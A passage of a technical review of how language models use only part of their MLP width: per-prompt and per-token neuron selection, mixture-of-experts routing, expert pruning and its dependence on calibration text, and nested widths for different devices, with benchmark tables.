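Choosing neurons per prompt closed 78% of the gap between the small and large dense models on coding and 62% on MMLU, but only about 30% on common sense and IFEval. Static pruning, which used one fixed set of 6,656 neurons for every prompt, closed 34% of the gap on coding and 17% on MMLU, even with the help of a teacher.

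The result is weak evidence about layers of ordinary width, because the 9B model has an expansion ratio of 12, 4.5 times the usual 8/3 for gated layers. Training the predictor and the model together may also have made the neurons more specialised.

The chosen neurons varied mainly by subject. Hou and colleagues compared the masks for 128 prompts from each of several datasets. The masks were similar for every subject in the first layer, but in later layers, maths and physics questions shared many neurons, as did computer science questions and coding tasks, while history and law used others. A single mask for a whole dataset, predicted from a short description of the task, worked nearly as well as one per prompt. With the single mask, the 9B model's coding average was 40.6, compared with 42.0 for per-prompt masks, and its MATH score was 36.8, compared with 36.7. These results agree with Siam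 and colleagues' finding that a small share of neurons can be critical for one task and matter little for others.

Choosing and loading the neurons took 0.11 seconds in a test with a 4,000-token prompt and four answers of 100 tokens. The whole test took 8.0 seconds with the dense 9B model, 6.1 with the masked one and 6.0 with the dense 3B model. The overall speedup from masking was therefore 1.3×, and the paper's claimed speedup of up to 1.8× matches only the time to the first token.

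In June 2026 Apple announced AFM 3 Core Advanced, an on-device model built on this technique. It has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the task. The full model stays in flash memory, which is large but slow, and the device loads the active part into working memory. While the model reads the prompt, a small dense block chooses groups of MLP weights, which Apple calls experts. It chooses again from time to time during the answer. Most of the active weights are shared and stay loaded, so the device moves less data from flash.

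Most models with experts swap them for every token, but Apple avoids this by choosing them once per prompt (Willison, 2026). For example, 1 billion weights stored at 4 bits each take 0.5 GB. If the flash memory delivered 2 GB per second, loading them would take a quarter of a second, which is acceptable once per request but far too long for every token.

The published results for this model cover only speech. With 1 billion parameters active, human graders gave its spoken output 4.15 on a five-point scale, against 3.87 for Apple's existing system. They preferred its dictation in 44.7% of comparisons and the old system's in 17.6%. Apple did not compare it with a dense 1B model or with all 20 billion parameters active, so these figures do not measure how much the inactive weights contribute.

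### Choosing neurons for each token

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDE*, made the choice for every token in ordinary dense models. They divided each layer's hidden neurons into groups of 32, 64 or 128 neighbours, and the attention heads into groups of three to five. A small router in each layer multiplies the token's vector by two thin matrices and produces two numbers per group, one for running it and one for skipping it. The larger number decides. The model's own weights stay frozen while the routers learn to minimise

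prediction loss + 20 × |target − average share skipped|

An optional second stage adds LoRA adapters to recover some of the lost quality.

The average counts attention and MLP layers equally, although the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B hold 4.2 times as many weights. With a 50% target, the routers skipped 63% of the attention groups and only 31% of the MLP groups, which is about 35% of a block's weights. Hu and colleagues also trained a version that had to skip about half of each. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, with the shares skipped before LoRA:

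| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | Attention skipped | MLP skipped | Accuracy | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0% | 0% | 71.6% | 71.4% |
| Learned static masks | 41.6% | 47.9% | 53.1% | 54.6% |
| Skipping whole layers per token | 56.7% | 38.7% | 42.5% | 61.6% |
| WIDE, groups of 32 | 63.1% | 30.7% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| WIDE, groups of 32, equal shares | 47.8% | 47.1% | 58.0% | 62.4% |
| WIDE, groups of 128, equal shares | 48.8% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 61.6% |

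The static masks come from the method of Huang and colleagues. The version with equal shares gives the fairest comparison with them, because the main version keeps far more of the MLP. In that comparison, choosing per token gained about 5 points without LoRA and 8 with it. Without LoRA, however, groups of 128 did worse than a static mask.

Applying the 50% target only to the MLP lowered accuracy to 58.7% before LoRA, compared with 69.3% when it was applied only to attention. This seems to conflict with the finding of Tigges and colleagues that a model can predict almost as well with 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts, but the size of the groups probably explains much of the difference. If a token needs a random 8% of the neurons, the chance that a group of 32 contains none of them is 0.92³², or 7%. For a group of 128, it is about 1 in 43,000. Neurons that work together are not necessarily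 neighbours, so skipping a group usually loses something. In the same experiments, WINA, a method that can drop individual activations, kept 68.5% accuracy at a 50% target without tuning.

Using large groups of neurons makes the computation faster. A GPU processes many tokens with the same weights at once, and giving each token its own copy of the weights it needs took roughly 1,000 times as much memory in Hu and colleagues' tests. Their software instead sorts the tokens separately for each neuron group, placing those that use the group together so the GPU can skip the empty blocks. With a 16,384-token input and half the groups skipped, an RTX 5090 processed the prompt up to 1.68 times as fast and generated text up to 1.55 times as fast. An older A100 did not match the speedup in prompt processing.

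Hu and colleagues measured speed using random masks with exactly the target sparsity instead of the masks their routers produced. The trained routers skip only about 30% of the MLP, so the accuracy and speed figures come from different workloads, and the speedup at the reported accuracy may be smaller than the one reported.

### A wide layer divided into experts

Mixture-of-experts models make the choice per token part of the architecture. For a token x, a layer of N small MLPs (the experts E₁ to E_N) computes

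MLP(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) Eⱼ(x)

The sum runs over the few experts that the router selects for that token, and gⱼ(x) is the weight it gives to expert j. Side by side, the experts form one very wide layer in which the router switches off all but a few blocks of neurons. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer has 128 experts of 768 neurons and uses 8 of the experts for each token. The layer's total hidden width is 98,304, or 48 times the model width, but each token uses only 6,144 neurons, or 3 times the model width, which is similar to the number in a dense model.

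The share of active experts has become very small in recent models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 6 of 384 routed experts in each layer, plus one that is always on, so each token uses 240 of the model's 15,360 routed experts. Because so few experts are active, *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) can run the model, which has 748.5 billion weights for text, on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. It keeps 7.6 GiB of weights in memory and reads experts from storage when needed. The developers fix the number of experts per token before training, so the small share is not evidence that the other experts are redundant.

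An existing dense layer can also be divided. Gao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *ToMoE*, froze the weights of dense models and learned several overlapping selections of hidden neurons, each of which serves as an expert. A router sends every token to one of them. Besides matching the original model's output probabilities, training pursued three aims. It held the widest expert to a set size, spread tokens evenly over the experts, and made the experts together cover as much of the original layer as possible. If sᵢⱼ is 1 when expert i includes neuron j, then

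uⱼ = 1 − (1 − s₁ⱼ)(1 − s₂ⱼ)…(1 − s_Nⱼ)

is 1 when at least one expert includes the neuron, and a penalty pushes the average of uⱼ towards 1. The method also prunes attention.

With half of its parameters active, LLaMA-2-7B had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 8.36, compared with 5.12 for the full model and 9.84 for the best static method in the comparison. Choosing the active parameters for each token therefore avoided about a quarter of the static method's increase in log-perplexity. For the 13B model it avoided only about a tenth, with a perplexity of 6.78 compared with 4.57 for the full model and 7.11 for the static method. Gao and colleagues conclude that mixtures of experts already exist inside dense models. However, most of the increase remained in both models, so their neurons do not seem to divide neatly into a few experts.

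### Deleting whole experts

Whether a mixture-of-experts layer needs all its experts is a question about static redundancy, and researchers can test it by deleting some. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by the average size of its weighted output, counting only the tokens on which the router chose it:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that use expert j

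Suppose one expert serves 1% of tokens with a weighted output of size 5, and another serves half of all tokens with a weighted output of size 0.5. Averaging over all tokens gives scores of 0.05 and 0.25, so the first expert would be removed. REAP averages only over the tokens each expert serves, which gives scores of 5 and 0.5, so it removes the second. The router then picks its usual number of experts from those that remain.

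Lasby and colleagues deleted 25% and 50% of the experts in every layer, with no retraining. Each cell gives the score of the full model and then the scores after the two cuts:

| Test | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55.8 → 55.1 → 54.1 | 63.6 → 62.4 → 61.9 | 63.1 → 64.0 → 62.4 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 88.8 → 85.7 | – | – |
| Creative writing | 81.1 → 80.4 → 71.8 | – | – |
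| Tool use | – | 69.0 → 69.8 → 67.4 | 66.6 → 63.5 → 56.4 |
| Multiple choice | 72.1 → 66.5 → 50.3 | 75.0 → 74.8 → 69.2 | 78.0 → 77.3 → 64.3 |

Removing half the experts barely reduced coding accuracy, but it lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 6 to 22 points. Much of this difference comes from the calibration text. Lasby and colleagues used code as the calibration text when choosing which experts to remove for the coding tests. When they used web text instead, coding accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to zero. Pruning with code therefore removed experts that code did not need, many of which were useful for other tasks.

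Deleting rarely used experts also hurt performance. When Lasby and colleagues removed the half of Qwen3-Coder's experts that the router chose least often, its coding score fell from 63.6 to 1.0.

Later studies confirm that the calibration text decides which skills survive:

- With maths text, *OMP-MoE* (2026) removed half of Qwen3-30B's experts and scored 89.8% on GSM8K, against 89.1% for the full model. With code, it scored 89.6% on the HumanEval programming test, against 93.3%.
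- *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) removed 30% of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the model scored 14.8% after calibration on a general mixture and 51.6% after calibration on code alone. On HumanEval the order reversed, at 71.3% and 66.5%.
- Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, report that English text alone was enough to preserve gpt-oss-20b's performance in seven languages, and that larger samples helped little.

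In November 2026 Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, applied REAP to Qwen3-30B for five tasks at a web-hosting company, with 2,000 examples of each in up to 35 languages. They calibrated on the company's own conversations, and at least 68% of the calibration text was in English, because all the standing instructions to the model were. The scores were:

| Task | Full model | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed |
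|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting colours and fonts in a request | 98.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Extracting brand names | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Sorting products into categories | 81.7 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Describing a web domain | 93.5 | 80.5 | 71.3 |
| Writing marketing emails in HTML | 70.2 | 71.1 | 45.2 |

Across the two writing tasks, the model kept 93.6% of its original quality after the smaller cut and 70.3% after the larger one. A second model, Nemotron, kept only 42.8% after the larger cut, although its email score was poor to begin with. Many failures were in form more than content. Most of the email losses came from invalid output, broken mobile layouts or answers that never ended, and most of the failed domain descriptions in other languages copied an English phrase from the prompt. As with the dense models that Siam and colleagues pruned, much of the damage did not show in short answers.

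If experts were redundant because they duplicated one another, merging similar ones should work better than deleting them. Lasby and colleagues analysed a merge that averages two experts and adds their router weights. If r is the share of the pair's combined weight that the router gives to the first expert, the unavoidable error is roughly

average of (gᵢ + gⱼ)² × variance of r × average of ‖Eᵢ − Eⱼ‖²

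It vanishes only if the two experts do the same thing or the router always mixes them in the same proportion. In the web-hosting tests, Rasymas and Kvedaras compared REAP with a newer merging method that does not add the router weights. Deleting experts was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons, and merging them was significantly better in 2. With a quarter of the experts removed, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its writing quality after deleting and 62.5% after merging. The surplus in these layers therefore seems to be mostly specialised experts that a given task does not need, with far fewer duplicates.

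Scoring experts individually can still miss dependence between them. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) finds that routers choose some pairs of experts far more often than chance predicts, and others far less often. If two experts each serve 5% of tokens, they would appear together on 0.25% of tokens if chosen independently. If they appear together on 2%, deleting one also affects the conditions under which the other operates.

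Even the general losses are small compared with those of dense models pruned by half without retraining. But with half its experts removed, an MLP layer in Qwen3-30B is still 24 times as wide as the residual stream, so expert pruning is weak evidence that a dense layer only 4 times as wide has unneeded neurons.

### Nested widths for different devices

The width can also depend on the device instead of the input. MatFormer, a design that Google uses in its Gemma 3n models, trains several widths together so that a narrower MLP is the front part of the wider one. A layer cut to width m computes

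MLP_m(x) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ hᵢ(x) bᵢ

where hᵢ(x) is neuron i's activation and bᵢ its outgoing weights. A phone with little memory can load only the first m neurons, and a larger device can load them all. No one has to prune or retrain the model in between.

The order of the neurons matters because the earlier ones are trained more often. Suppose each training step picks one of four widths at random, from a quarter of the layer to all of it. The first quarter of the neurons takes part in every step and must be able to work without the rest, while the last quarter takes part in only one step in four and learns to add to what the others already do. *MoSE* (2026) extends adjustable widths to mixture-of-experts models. It can run all the chosen experts at one reduced width, or use the router's output to give each token's experts different widths within a fixed computing budget.

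Nested training puts the most important neurons first, so removing the last ones reduces the model's performance only modestly. An ordinary layer's neurons are not ordered by importance, so cutting it at the same point would remove important and unimportant neurons alike.
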